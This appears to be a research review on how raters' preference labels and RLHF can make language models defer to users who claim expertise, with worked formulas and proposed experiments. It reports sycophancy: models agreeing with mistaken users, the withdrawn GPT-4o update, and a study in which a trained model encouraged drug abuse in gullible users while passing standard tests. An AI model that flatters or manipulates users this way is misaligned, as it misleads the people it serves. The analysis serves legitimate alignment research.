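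The evidence on stakes is less consistent than these experiments suggest. On topics where people already had attitudes, Kumkale and colleagues found almost the same effect of credibility in low-stakes studies (0.31) and high-stakes ones (0.33). On new topics, they had only two high-stakes data sets. They compared separate experiments that differed in many ways, and their sample did not include the 1981 study, so their result does not refute that study. Still, we have better reason to expect a credential to influence raters who lack knowledge than raters who merely lack a personal stake.

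Effort alone may not protect a rater from being swayed by a source's credibility either. In *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (Chaiken and Maheswaran, 1994), participants read a description of an invented answering machine, supposedly from either Consumer Reports, a respected product-testing magazine, or a pamphlet from the discount chain Kmart. Participants who thought their opinions were unimportant followed the source, whatever the arguments. Those who thought their opinions mattered followed the arguments when these were clear and contradicted the source. But when the arguments were mixed, the source influenced how even these motivated readers interpreted them.

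Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) dispute the division into two processes and treat a source's expertise and an argument alike, as evidence for a conclusion. Their view leads to a similar expectation about raters, because a rater can understand "I am a cardiologist" in a second but needs some knowledge to assess an explanation of fluid retention.

### From being persuaded to judging a reply

A paid rater resembles the students with little at stake, because the rater is not responsible for the heart patient. The rater may also have limited time and no way to check the medical claim. Payment and quality checks can make raters more careful, but they do not teach them cardiology.

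For source credibility to affect a label, the user's credential must make the rater more confident in the user's claim, and the rater must then prefer the answer that agrees with the claim. Persuasion experiments measure the first step, usually after people have heard only one side. Raters also read an answer that explains why the user is wrong, and they may trust the assistant that wrote it more or less than they trust the user.

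Two small data sets that Kumkale and colleagues took from experiments by Gillig and Greenwald (1974) suggest that a source's credibility has less influence when people also see arguments defending the view the source attacks. The effect of credibility was 0.37 standard deviations with such arguments and 1.02 without them. If raters behave similarly, a credential should influence them less when the competing answer explains the error than when it simply denies the claim.

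### Politeness towards people of higher rank

A rater might also favour the yielding answer without believing it. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's theory of politeness starts from the idea of face, the public self-image that people want others to respect. Contradicting someone threatens their face. Brown and Levinson express the weight of the threat as a sum:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how serious an imposition the act is in their culture. Suppose D is 2 and R is 3 on an arbitrary scale, and P is 1 for a student and 4 for a professor. The three values add up to 6 for contradicting the student and 9 for contradicting the professor, so the same correction could look acceptable when made to the student but rude when made to the professor.

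The theory concerns how speakers choose their words, so applying it to onlookers such as raters is an inference. As the weight rises, speakers first soften the message or make it less direct, and they stay silent only at the extreme, so the theory does not imply that people must agree with a professor. An assistant can tell the cardiologist that his experience is valuable and still explain why ibuprofen is dangerous. Politeness gives a rater the most reason to choose the yielding answer when the only alternative is blunt.

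Expertise is also different from power, and a cardiologist has no authority over a chatbot or an anonymous rater. Raters may also think that an assistant should be polite to every user, in which case a credential would add little. A claim of rank, such as "I run this hospital", might affect politeness more than a claim of knowledge would.

Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe a related motive, the wish to get on with other people. In one experiment, participants were about to discuss an issue with a partner whose views they knew. Those who had first read stories about getting along with others expressed opinions much closer to the partner's than those who had read stories about finding the right answer. This motive would be more relevant to someone continuing a conversation than to a paid rater who will never meet the user.

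### Why a credential might not help, or might backfire

Research on taking advice gives some reason to expect resistance. In a typical judge-advisor experiment, a participant makes an estimate, sees an advisor's estimate and then gives a final one. Researchers calculate the weight of the advice by dividing how far the participant moved by the distance between the two initial estimates. Someone who starts at 40, hears 60 and ends at 46 has given the advice a weight of 6/20, or 0.3. People generally move less than halfway, even when averaging the two estimates would be more accurate.

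This tendency could protect raters who already have a view. It would do much less to protect someone who has no idea whether ibuprofen is safe in heart failure, because they have no initial answer to hold on to. The larger effects that Kumkale and colleagues found among people without existing attitudes are consistent with this.

Raters may also respond differently to a credential when its owner announces it. In the experiments by Hovland and Weiss and by Petty and colleagues, the researchers told participants who the source was. A chat user states his own credential, and he wants the assistant to accept his claim. Some raters may find this boastful or suspect that he is lying, and a false claim about basic medicine would give them more reason to doubt him.

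Raters may also hold an assistant to a higher standard when it talks to an expert. They could reasonably think that correcting a cardiologist is more valuable because a cardiologist needs precise information, can follow a technical explanation and might act on a mistake. This is plausible, but it is not a finding from the persuasion experiments, which did not examine how a third party should answer an expert.

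### Different predictions for easy and hard questions

These influences would leave different patterns in the labels. A simple addition to the Bradley-Terry formula makes the differences visible. The yielding answer's lead over the correction could be

lead = a(2q − 1) + s

Here q is the probability the rater assigns to the user's claim, a is how much the rater cares about accuracy, and s is how much more tactful the yielding answer seems. A credential could raise q by making the claim more believable, a by making accuracy seem more important, or s by making contradiction seem ruder.

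The table works through an invented example. The rater initially gives the user's claim a 1% probability on the easy question and, having no idea of the answer, 50% on the hard one. As in the earlier Bayesian example, an ordinary user's assertion multiplies the odds by 1.5 and a claimed expert's by 3. Without a credential, a is 2 and s is 0. Each later row changes only one thing: belief in the claim, tact (s rises to 0.3) or the demand for accuracy (a rises to 3).

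| What the credential changes | Yielding answer chosen, easy question | Yielding answer chosen, hard question |
|---|---|---|
| No credential | 13% | 60% |
| Belief in the claim | 13% | 73% |
| Tact | 16% | 67% |
| Demand for accuracy | 5% | 65% |

If credentials influence raters by changing what they believe, they should matter mainly on hard questions. A rater who is sure that sound cannot travel through a vacuum will not change their mind because someone claims to be a physicist. Crowdworkers already made more mistakes on hard questions in Sharma and colleagues' test of misconceptions.

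Politeness should affect easy questions too. In the example, it adds 0.3 to the lead in both cases. The change in percentage points is smaller on the easy question because few raters choose the yielding answer to begin with, so experimenters should compare leads as well as percentages. Wording the correction more gently should shrink an effect of politeness and leave an effect of belief largely intact. Letting raters look up the facts should do the reverse.

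A greater demand for accuracy makes raters act more firmly on what they already believe. On easy questions, this favours the correction. On hard ones, it can favour either side, and in the example it slightly favours the user because his assertion has already made the rater 60% confident that he is right. A single average over easy and hard questions could hide these effects, since opposite effects could cancel out.

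Raters who don't know the answer to a hard question can reasonably be swayed by someone who claims to be an expert, so a credential effect on such questions would not prove that the raters were careless. A model that knows more medicine than the rater may have good reason to keep its answer despite the same claim, but the preference label records only the rater's choice and not how unsure the rater was. Sensible labels from raters who don't know the answer could therefore teach a better-informed model to yield when it should not.

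## Do raters favour deference more when the user claims credentials?

No published experiment seems to answer this question directly, at least in the machine-learning literature. Researchers have studied only parts of it.

Several studies, including one by Kumar and Chopra, vary the user's stated expertise and measure how models respond. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), describing users as beginners, intermediate or advanced changed each model's rate of agreement with wrong opinions by at most 4.4 percentage points. A model's behaviour reflects all of its training, so these results cannot show what raters preferred.

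Other studies ask people what they like without offering a choice between yielding and correcting. In *ExPerT* (2026), 16 people rated three answers to questions they had submitted earlier. One answer ignored their expertise, one was tailored to the level they had reported, and one was tailored to the level a system had guessed. On a five-point scale, the tailored answers averaged 4.01 and 3.98, both significantly higher than the untailored ones. Tailoring differs from deference, since an answer can be written for a specialist and still tell them they are wrong.

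Consistent with this, *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) found in chat logs that users seemed less satisfied when the assistant underestimated their expertise, especially on complex tasks. The analysis is correlational and relies on predictions of both expertise and satisfaction, but it suggests a possible confound in measuring the credential effect. Raters might reject a correction that explains to a cardiologist what heart failure is because it is patronising, and an experimenter could mistake this for a preference for deference.

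### How often users state a credential

There also seems to be no published count of credential claims in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena or Community Alignment. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) provides the nearest figure, using the full ChatGPT histories of volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A language model found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages, and classed 25.1% of those under "job and education". Multiplying the two gives about 8.7% of all messages.

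The share of messages that claim expertise is probably much lower, because the category also covers students asking about coursework and people mentioning their salaries or job searches. But a credential in an opening message can affect how a rater reads the whole conversation, so the share of conversations affected could be higher than the share of messages. People testing chatbots on a public website may disclose less than people using their own accounts.

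Counting credentials automatically is error-prone. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), human annotators doubted or rejected 1,225 traits extracted from users' conversations. About 54% of these were overgeneralised from a single piece of evidence, and 16% came from confusing the user with the subject of the task, a fictional character or something the assistant had added. *Trust No Bot* (2024) reports that story generation was the most frequent task in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, because of some very heavy users. A search of such logs for "I am a doctor" would therefore match many fictional characters.

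Even an accurate search might find too few useful comparisons. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded 18,060 comparisons from HH-RLHF, and in about 2,700 of them exactly one answer wrongly agreed with the user. If the user stated a credential in 2% of those, about 55 comparisons would be relevant, and the estimate of how often raters chose the agreeing answer would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. At 8.7%, about 240 would be relevant, and the margin would be about 6 points. The full dataset is larger than their sample, but a modest credential effect would still be hard to detect.

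### What matched prompts could show

With enough cases, a researcher could pair each message that states a credential with a similar one that does not, keeping only comparisons in which one answer agrees with the user and the other objects. A logistic regression could then estimate

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bC + cR + dCR

Here p is the probability that the rater chooses the agreeing answer, C is 1 if the user states a credential, and R is 1 if the user is right. The credential effect in log-odds is b for users who are wrong and b + d for users who are right.

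Leaving out R, whether the user is right, would be a serious mistake because real experts are right more often. Suppose raters ignore credentials and choose the agreeing answer 85% of the time when the user is right and 45% when the user is wrong. If users with credentials are right 80% of the time and other users 60%, raters will choose the agreeing answer 77% of the time for users with credentials and 69% for the others. The 8-point gap would look like a credential effect when there is none.

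Experts also ask harder questions, and raters may accept wrong answers to hard questions more often, regardless of who asks. Experts write with more technical detail and perhaps more confidence, which may influence raters even if the writer never mentions a job. Matching on topic, difficulty and style would help, but only to the extent that researchers can measure them.

A claimed credential may also change the answers being rated. A model that reads "I am a cardiologist" may write a more technical correction or a more flattering concession than it would for anyone else. Raters then compare different answers from those they would have seen without the credential, and matching on the user's message cannot fix this. Existing data could therefore show that raters favour deference much more when users claim credentials, but an experiment would have to confirm that the credential caused the difference.

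### Judging answers to one's own question

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) pair an answer that agrees with a mistaken user with one that corrects them. For each pair, P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer. Their measure of bias on a given prompt is the average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over these pairs, so a positive average means the labels favour agreement. The credential effect on that prompt is then the average with the credential minus the average without it. This effect may also depend on whether the rater wrote the message.

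They offer two reasons why the average might be positive. Raters may like an answer that supports the user or saves the user embarrassment, even if they do not share the user's belief. Or raters may favour the answer that matches their own belief, which will be the wrong one whenever they share the user's misconception. The second reason leads to their author-coupling conjecture. If raters' preference for their own beliefs is a large part of the bias, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, and training on such labels should produce more sycophantic reward models and assistants.

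People who wrote a mistaken claim could choose the answer that agrees with it much more often than independent raters do. Suppose, for illustration, that people who hold a misconception choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time and everyone else chooses it 30% of the time. People who sincerely wrote the mistaken claim hold the misconception, so they would choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time. If one in five independent raters shares the misconception, independent raters as a group would choose that answer 40% of the time.

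The paper does not test the conjecture, and there seems to be no direct test elsewhere. The conjecture could be wrong, because people who ask about their own work may know enough to spot a bad answer and may need a correct one to use. In the experiments on personal advice, Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred replies that affirmed them, and that this preference did not vary significantly with the traits they measured. But no outsiders rated the same replies, so the experiments cannot show whether being the author made a difference.

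A label that favours agreement means something different when the rater wrote the message being answered. A cardiologist who labels answers to his own message already believes his claim and doesn't need his title to persuade him, although announcing it may make a correction more embarrassing. If cardiologists preferred agreement more than other people rating answers to their own messages, that might reflect their confidence or their knowledge. Only an independent rater's choice can show deference to someone else's asserted authority, because that rater knows only that a stranger has claimed a title and must decide how much to trust it.

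### Who wrote the prompts in the main datasets

The three datasets assign the rater's role differently, although all of them rely heavily on people judging answers to their own messages.

| Dataset | Author of the prompt | The rater's task |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | The rater | Choose the more helpful and honest of two answers, then continue the conversation |
| Chatbot Arena | The rater | Vote for one of two anonymous models, a tie or "both are bad" |
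| Community Alignment | A language model for 62,295 opening prompts; the rater for 27,961 opening prompts and every later one | Choose among four answers, using personal opinion alone |

The HH-RLHF workers wrote the requests themselves, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced the data, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe them as judging answers as if they had written the requests. Because the workers were paid to think of things to ask, a false claim in a message might be a test of the model, and a statement like "I am a doctor" might be invented. Anthropic told them that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred answers containing web links that did not work.

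In some studies, such as *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (2021), raters choose between answers while imagining that they typed the question themselves. These raters have no belief of their own to defend but might still take the user's side.

Chatbot Arena is the clearest case of author-coupled labelling, because visitors vote on answers to their own questions. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that they learn which models they were comparing only after voting. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) came close to testing the conjecture. It reports that experts who were given some of the same prompts and answers agreed with the visitors' votes 73–83% of the time. The experts agreed with each other more often, and the paper attributes most of the gap to visitors making mistakes or missing factual errors. These comparisons could be re-examined to see whether visitors sided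 with their own claims more than the experts did. However, the experts had been told to check facts with a search engine, so they differed from the visitors in more than authorship.

Community Alignment allows a comparison within one dataset because the same people judged answers to prompts they had written and prompts they had not. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the procedure, which leaves other differences between the two sets. Raters worked through the pre-written prompts first. Those prompts avoided physical health, politics and misinformation, and mostly asked for help with tasks such as travel planning or writing, so few of them would contain a mistaken claim. For their own prompts, raters were invited to discuss something important to them. The instructions also told them not to include identifying information, which may have led some to leave out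 their jobs.

Raters wrote the prompt in roughly three quarters of Community Alignment's comparisons, yet the overall preference for agreement was much weaker there than in HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena. Whether raters wrote the prompts themselves is therefore unlikely to be the only reason the datasets differ. A better test would take messages in which people made sincere mistakes and ask new raters to choose between the original pairs of answers under the same instructions. Only whether the rater had written the message would change.

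### An experiment on the credential effect

Testing the credential effect needs a similar experiment in which the credential varies. Independent raters would read the ibuprofen message with or without "I am a cardiologist" and choose between the same two prewritten answers, the dosing plan and the correction. In a second set of messages, the user would be right, for example in saying that ibuprofen can make heart failure worse, and raters would choose between an answer that agrees and one that wrongly objects. Varying both the credential and whether the user is right gives four conditions, which the researcher would repeat over many claims, both easy and hard.

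The two answers should be equally long, polite and technical, and neither should mention the user's job. The version without a credential should include some other personal detail, such as "I live near the coast", in case any detail makes raters warmer towards the user. A third version could say "I am an architect". If that made raters favour deference as much as "I am a cardiologist" did, they would be responding to professional status rather than relevant knowledge. Each rater should see only one version of each message, so they do not guess the purpose.

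To test the effect of claimed credentials, it would be safer to edit a single sentence than to have a model write separate messages for experts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write messages that pressured an assistant in various ways, including by claiming expertise or consensus. In a sample of 30 messages meant to use this tactic, two other models both judged it to be clearly present in 73% and the main source of pressure in 63%. The remaining 37% relied mainly on something else, such as flattery or urgency.

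How many labels would this take? Suppose the yielding answer wins 40% of comparisons when a mistaken user states no credential and 46% when the user states one. In log-odds, that is a shift of about 0.25. The usual formula for the number of labels in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 is for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With p₁ = 0.40 and p₂ = 0.46, n is about 1,065, and a slightly more exact formula gives 1,068. The experiment therefore needs about 1,070 independent labels per arm, or 2,140 across both arms, for mistaken users. Detecting a 3-point effect would take about 4,230 per arm.

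These figures assume that labels are independent, which would not be true if the same messages and raters appeared repeatedly. If the credential effect varied between messages with a standard deviation of 10 points, using 53 messages with 20 labels for each version would give roughly the same total number of labels as before but only about 65% power. Restoring 80% power would take 75 messages and 1,500 labels per arm. Extra raters cannot make up for too few messages, because they only measure the same messages more precisely.

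Collecting several labels from each rater causes a similar problem if each rater works in only one arm. If each gives 10 labels, and the correlation between one person's labels is 0.05, the required number of labels rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05, or 1.45, to about 1,550. Giving each rater some messages with credentials and others without would avoid much of this increase, because a rater's tendency to favour agreement would affect both arms.

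Comparing mistaken users with correct ones takes even more data. If raters choose agreement with correct users 80% of the time regardless of credentials, detecting that the effect of credentials is 6 points larger for mistaken users would require about 1,760 independent labels in each of the four conditions, or about 7,000 in total. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per human label, a company that trains assistants could easily afford this, and a university group probably could too.

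### What the results would mean

The hypothesis is about mistaken users, but the results for correct users help explain why an effect appears. The table lists some possible changes in how often raters choose the answer that agrees with the user when the user adds a relevant credential.

| User is wrong | User is right | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| +6 points | +4 points | Supports the hypothesis: raters trust the title whether or not the claim is true |
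| +6 points | No change | Supports it: the title helps only false claims |
| No change | +4 points | Weakens it: the title helps only true claims |
| −6 points | Any | Contradicts it: raters want experts corrected more often |

The first row is less odd than it looks, because the same shift in log-odds that moves 40% to 46% also moves 80% to about 84%. One would expect this result from raters who cannot check the claim and sensibly give experts more credit.

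Raters may favour deference to mistaken users more often when those users claim relevant credentials. This would be weaker evidence that the labels teach models to yield to authority if "I am an architect" or "I live near the coast" had the same effect. The labels would then favour deference to users who say something about themselves, and a model trained on them might not learn anything specific to expertise. If the effect appeared only on hard questions, it would support the narrower hypothesis that raters defer when they do not know the answer.

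With 1,070 labels per arm, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 4 points either side of the estimate, so an estimate of zero would rule out an effect of 6 points but not one of 3. To refute the hypothesis for these raters and messages, researchers would need to decide beforehand what size of effect is too small to matter, and collect enough labels to rule out anything larger.

It is harder to test raters who write the prompts themselves, since researchers can't randomly assign people to be cardiologists. They could instead ask real cardiologists to judge a list of medical statements, find some that they get wrong, and have them put those beliefs to an assistant. Half would be told to state their profession and half to leave it out, and both groups would choose between the same two prepared answers, one of which corrects the mistake. If those who stated their profession chose the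 correction less often, the difference would come from claiming authority rather than from medical knowledge, since both groups are cardiologists.

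## How does a bias in labels reach the trained model?

A bias in preference labels could shrink or grow when the reward model learns from the labels, and again when RLHF trains the assistant on the reward model's scores. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira and colleagues work out when the bias grows, assuming unlimited labels and perfect optimisation.

### From rewards to answers

RLHF trades high rewards against staying close to the starting model, which is usually the model after SFT. For each prompt x, the best trade-off is

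π(y|x) = start(y|x) · exp(βr(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here start(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and r is the reward. Z(x) is the average of exp(βr) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A larger β makes training favour high rewards more strongly. This β is the reciprocal of the β in DPO, where a larger value keeps the model closer to its starting point.

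In this idealised form, training only changes how often the model gives answers it could already give. It multiplies each answer's probability by exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales. With β = 1, if one answer's reward is 1 higher than another's, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7.

Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with a mistaken user and 0 for one that corrects the user. Shapira and colleagues prove that

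change in the probability of agreement = Cov(A, exp(βr)) / Z

where the covariance is over the starting model's answers. It is positive when agreeing answers have a higher average weight than correcting ones. Suppose the starting model agrees 20% of the time, and the average weight is 1.5 for agreeing answers and 1 for corrections. Before rescaling, the shares become 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so agreement rises to 0.3/1.1, or about 27%. Put another way, training multiplies the odds of agreement by the ratio of the two average weights.

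The same ratio has little effect on a model that already gives the same answer nearly every time. If the starting model agreed with a mistaken user once in 1,000 answers, a ratio of 1.5 would raise this to about 1.5 in 1,000. A modest bias in the labels should therefore matter most on questions where the starting model's answers vary.

When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the two average weights differ only because the average rewards differ. Agreement therefore rises under weak optimisation if the reward tilt is positive and falls if it is negative.

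### Where the tilt comes from

Labels can bias a model toward agreement only when raters compare an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects them. If a rater compares two dosing plans for the cardiologist, the label may show which plan is clearer, but not whether either is better than a correction. In the datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded, only 13–20% of pairs contained exactly one answer that wrongly agreed with the user, so most of those labels provide little information about whether raters prefer agreement to correction.

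If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the tilt on a prompt equals the raters' average log-odds of preferring the agreeing answer in these mixed pairs. This average can be negative even if raters prefer the agreeing answer in most comparisons, because a few agreeing answers that almost always lose can outweigh many that win slightly more than half the time. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are mild and raters prefer them to a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth recommends a dangerous dose and raters prefer it only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer the agreeing answer in 54% of comparisons, but the tilt is 0.9 × ln(60/40) + 0.1 × ln(1/99), or about −0.09.

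Labels like these could still make a model much more sycophantic. Very weak optimisation slightly reduces agreement because it makes the dangerous answers rarer. Once they are rare, further optimisation mostly favours the mild agreeing answers over the corrections. If all corrections have the same reward, agreement rises above its starting level when β passes about 0.1. At β = 5, a model that initially agreed 20% of the time would agree 63% of the time.

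Shapira and colleagues construct an example of the reverse, in which a few corrections earn very high rewards. Weak optimisation increases agreement in this example, but strong optimisation reduces it. The sign of the tilt therefore reliably predicts whether training will increase agreement only while the model stays close to its starting point.

Errors in the reward model add uncertainty, and they matter more for credentials than for agreement in general. Suppose all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and the reward model's predictions for mixed pairs are off by 2 percentage points on average. Under the bound derived by Shapira and colleagues, the tilt could differ from the raters' average log-odds by up to 0.02/(0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.22. The credential effect is the difference between two such averages, so it could be off by up to 0.44. If credentials made raters choose deference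 46% of the time instead of 40%, the log-odds would rise by only about 0.25, which a fairly accurate reward model could miss.

### A credential gap alongside less deference

An invented example shows what would happen if the reward model did learn that difference. Suppose the starting model defers to a mistaken user 20% of the time, whether or not the user claims a credential. Deferential answers beat corrections in 40% of comparisons when the user claims no credential and in 46% when the user claims one. To keep the arithmetic simple, all deferential answers to a message have the same reward, and so do all corrections.

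The tilt is then ln(40/60), or −0.41, without a credential and ln(46/54), or −0.16, with one. Training multiplies the odds of deference by exp(β × tilt). At β = 5, the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.25 × (40/60)⁵ = 0.033 without a credential, and to 0.25 × (46/54)⁵ = 0.112 with one.

| β | Deference without a credential | Deference with a credential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 14% | 18% |
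| 5 | 3% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 5% |

These labels discourage deference to all users. Before training, the model deferred equally often to users who claimed a credential and users who didn't. After training at β = 5, it defers about three times as often to those who claim one. A developer who tracked only the average rate of deference would see a clear improvement.

The same six-point effect does more damage when raters already lean towards agreement. If deference won 58% of comparisons without a credential (as wrongly agreeing answers did in HH-RLHF) and 64% with one, training at β = 5 would raise the model's rate of deference from 20% to 56% without the credential and to 82% with it.

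A real starting model might already defer more to claimed experts. To separate that habit from the effect of the labels, researchers could divide the odds of deference with a credential by the odds without one, before and after preference optimisation. In the original example, this ratio rises from 1 to about 3.4. If the credential made no difference to the rewards, the ratio would stay the same, even if deference became much rarer or more common.

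A model can learn to treat a group of users differently even when the group is small, as the group of users who mention a credential may be. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, simulated users discussed personal problems with a chatbot therapist. Some had background details suggesting that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and they gave high ratings to answers that encouraged harmful behaviour, such as drug abuse. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving other users appropriate advice. Standard tests often found little or no increase in sycophancy in the manipulative models.

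A language model supplied the ratings in that experiment, and the two groups wanted very different answers. A six-point credential effect would be a much weaker signal. Still, the result makes it less likely that a model would fail to learn the effect merely because credentials are rare.

### When accurate labels teach a shortcut

Preference labels could also teach deference to credentials even if credentials do not sway the raters. Suppose raters always choose the accurate answer, and users in the data are right 80% of the time when they state a credential and 60% of the time when they do not. A reward model that could check every claim would learn to reward accuracy. One that cannot check the claims can still use the credential and whether each answer agrees with the user. Its best prediction is that raters will prefer the agreeing answer in 80% of comparisons when the user states a credential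 and in 60% otherwise. It would therefore score the agreeing answer higher by ln(80/20), or about 1.39, with a credential and by ln(60/40), or about 0.41, without one.

The reward model would apply the same leads when the user is wrong, because it cannot distinguish those cases. With β = 1, a starting model that defers to mistaken users 20% of the time would end up deferring 50% of the time to those who claim a credential and 27% of the time to others, even though every label behind this change is correct. These raters respond only to accuracy, so an experiment that showed them the same message with and without a credential would find no credential effect. Labels can therefore teach deference to authority even when credentials do not influence the raters.

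In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) use "shortcut" for a feature that often accompanies preferred answers in training data but is not what people want. They give agreement as an example. If most preferred answers agree with the user, a reward model may learn to favour agreement and then fail when the better answer disagrees.

Testing a reward model on more data of the same kind may not reveal the problem. In the invented example, a reward model that always sided with users who state a credential would be right in 80% of the comparisons involving them. Its mistakes would all be in the cases that matter, where those users are wrong.

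A reward model that lacks the information behind the labels can teach the wrong behavior. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues simulated a robot arm feeding a person with a spoon. They generated preference labels from a known true reward, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train the robot. When the reward model could observe everything relevant, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. When the reward model could not observe the food, success fell to 4%, because the robot learned to bring the spoon near the mouth while spilling the food. A robot trained directly on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the failure came from the learned reward.

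A factual claim that a reward model cannot check is like the food it cannot see, and agreement with a credentialed user is like the position of the spoon. The comparison is loose because a language-based reward model encodes many facts, which may well include the risk of ibuprofen in heart failure. The model would be most likely to rely on agreement as a shortcut when a claim is obscure.

The closest experiment with language models added a phrase of agreement to the training data instead of a credential. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built 1,727 examples in which a user hesitantly suggested the correct answer to a question. They added "Yes, you are right." to the start of the preferred answer 80% of the time and to the rejected answer 20% of the time. They then trained a Llama model with SFT, an ordinary reward model and reinforcement learning, and sampled 50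 answers to each test prompt. For 93% of the prompts, all 50 answers contained the phrase.

Some of this came from SFT, which had already trained the model on the preferred answers and therefore on the phrase. But the reward model clearly mattered too, since the figure was about 20% when the researchers used one trained to ignore the phrase. Because the suggested answers in the constructed examples were correct, the experiment shows only that a model can learn to overuse words of agreement, not that it would endorse a false claim.

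The phrase was also fixed and easy to detect. To learn the credential shortcut, a reward model would have to combine two features, the user's claim of expertise and the answer's agreement with the user. Wang and colleagues did not test whether it would. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* that developers often build a reward model from one that has been through SFT, so it may inherit and amplify patterns that are irrelevant to people's preferences. If the SFT model already linked credentials with being right, the reward model could start with that link, which might make the shortcut easier to learn.

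Relying on a credential is also reasonable for a reward model without better evidence. This reliance causes errors when the assistant has better evidence than the reward model, because training then teaches the assistant to abandon well-supported answers. It also causes errors if credentials are less trustworthy in real use than in the training data, for instance because people learn that claiming one gets them the answer they want.

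### The tilt in existing reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set with the same hesitant suggestions and "are you sure" challenges. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons, the largest of which had about 7 billion parameters.

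On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the average reward was higher for agreeing with the user's mistake than for correcting it. The share was similar across the reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Optimisation would therefore push a model towards the user's mistake on many prompts, although these reward models favoured correction on most.

The model was instructed to support the user in one set of answers and to put factual accuracy first in the other, so the agreeing answers may also have been warmer or less hedged. Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment and acknowledge that part of the measured tilt may reflect style. A reward model that gives higher scores to an encouraging tone would still reward sycophantic answers if they tend to have that tone, but in that case rewriting the corrections more warmly might remove much of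 the tilt.

They next tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour. They applied best-of-N selection to a different model, which had been through SFT but not preference optimisation, and did not tell it to agree or disagree. As N increased, agreement became more common on prompts with a positive tilt and less common on prompts with a negative tilt. The tilt may differ from one kind of prompt to another, which could help explain why selection by reward increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others in the earlier tests by Sharma and colleagues.

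The result partly follows from the method, because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers. It is still informative, because a different model wrote the answers and best-of-N depends on the highest rewards, which need not follow the average. Shapira and colleagues also found more sycophancy in a version of the answer-writing model trained with reinforcement learning. However, they used a ready-made version and did not train it against the reward models they had measured, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the tilt.

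The user was hesitant in one type of prompt and doubtful in the other, but neither type included a credential such as "I am a cardiologist". Researchers could use the same method to measure the effect of a credential by adding one to each prompt, scoring the same 128 answers again and seeing how the tilt changed. Reusing the answers would keep their style constant. The change in tilt would show what the reward model had learned about credentials, whether from biased labels, a shortcut or the language model it was built on.

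### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The update flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI admitted in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account later that week. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

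This explanation fits the theory and does not require users or raters to have changed their preferences. When a developer adds rewards together, the tilt of the total is the weighted sum of their tilts. For illustration, if the primary reward had a tilt of −0.4 and the thumbs ratings had a tilt of +0.6, weights of 70% and 30% would give a total of −0.10, which discourages agreement, while equal weights would give +0.10, which encourages it.

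User ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude are separate evidence that a thumbs-up can reward the wrong answers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, value judgments or actions, such as those where Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers also found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers did not reliably penalise answers carrying these risks. The ratings are observational, so people who have such conversations may simply rate more generously.

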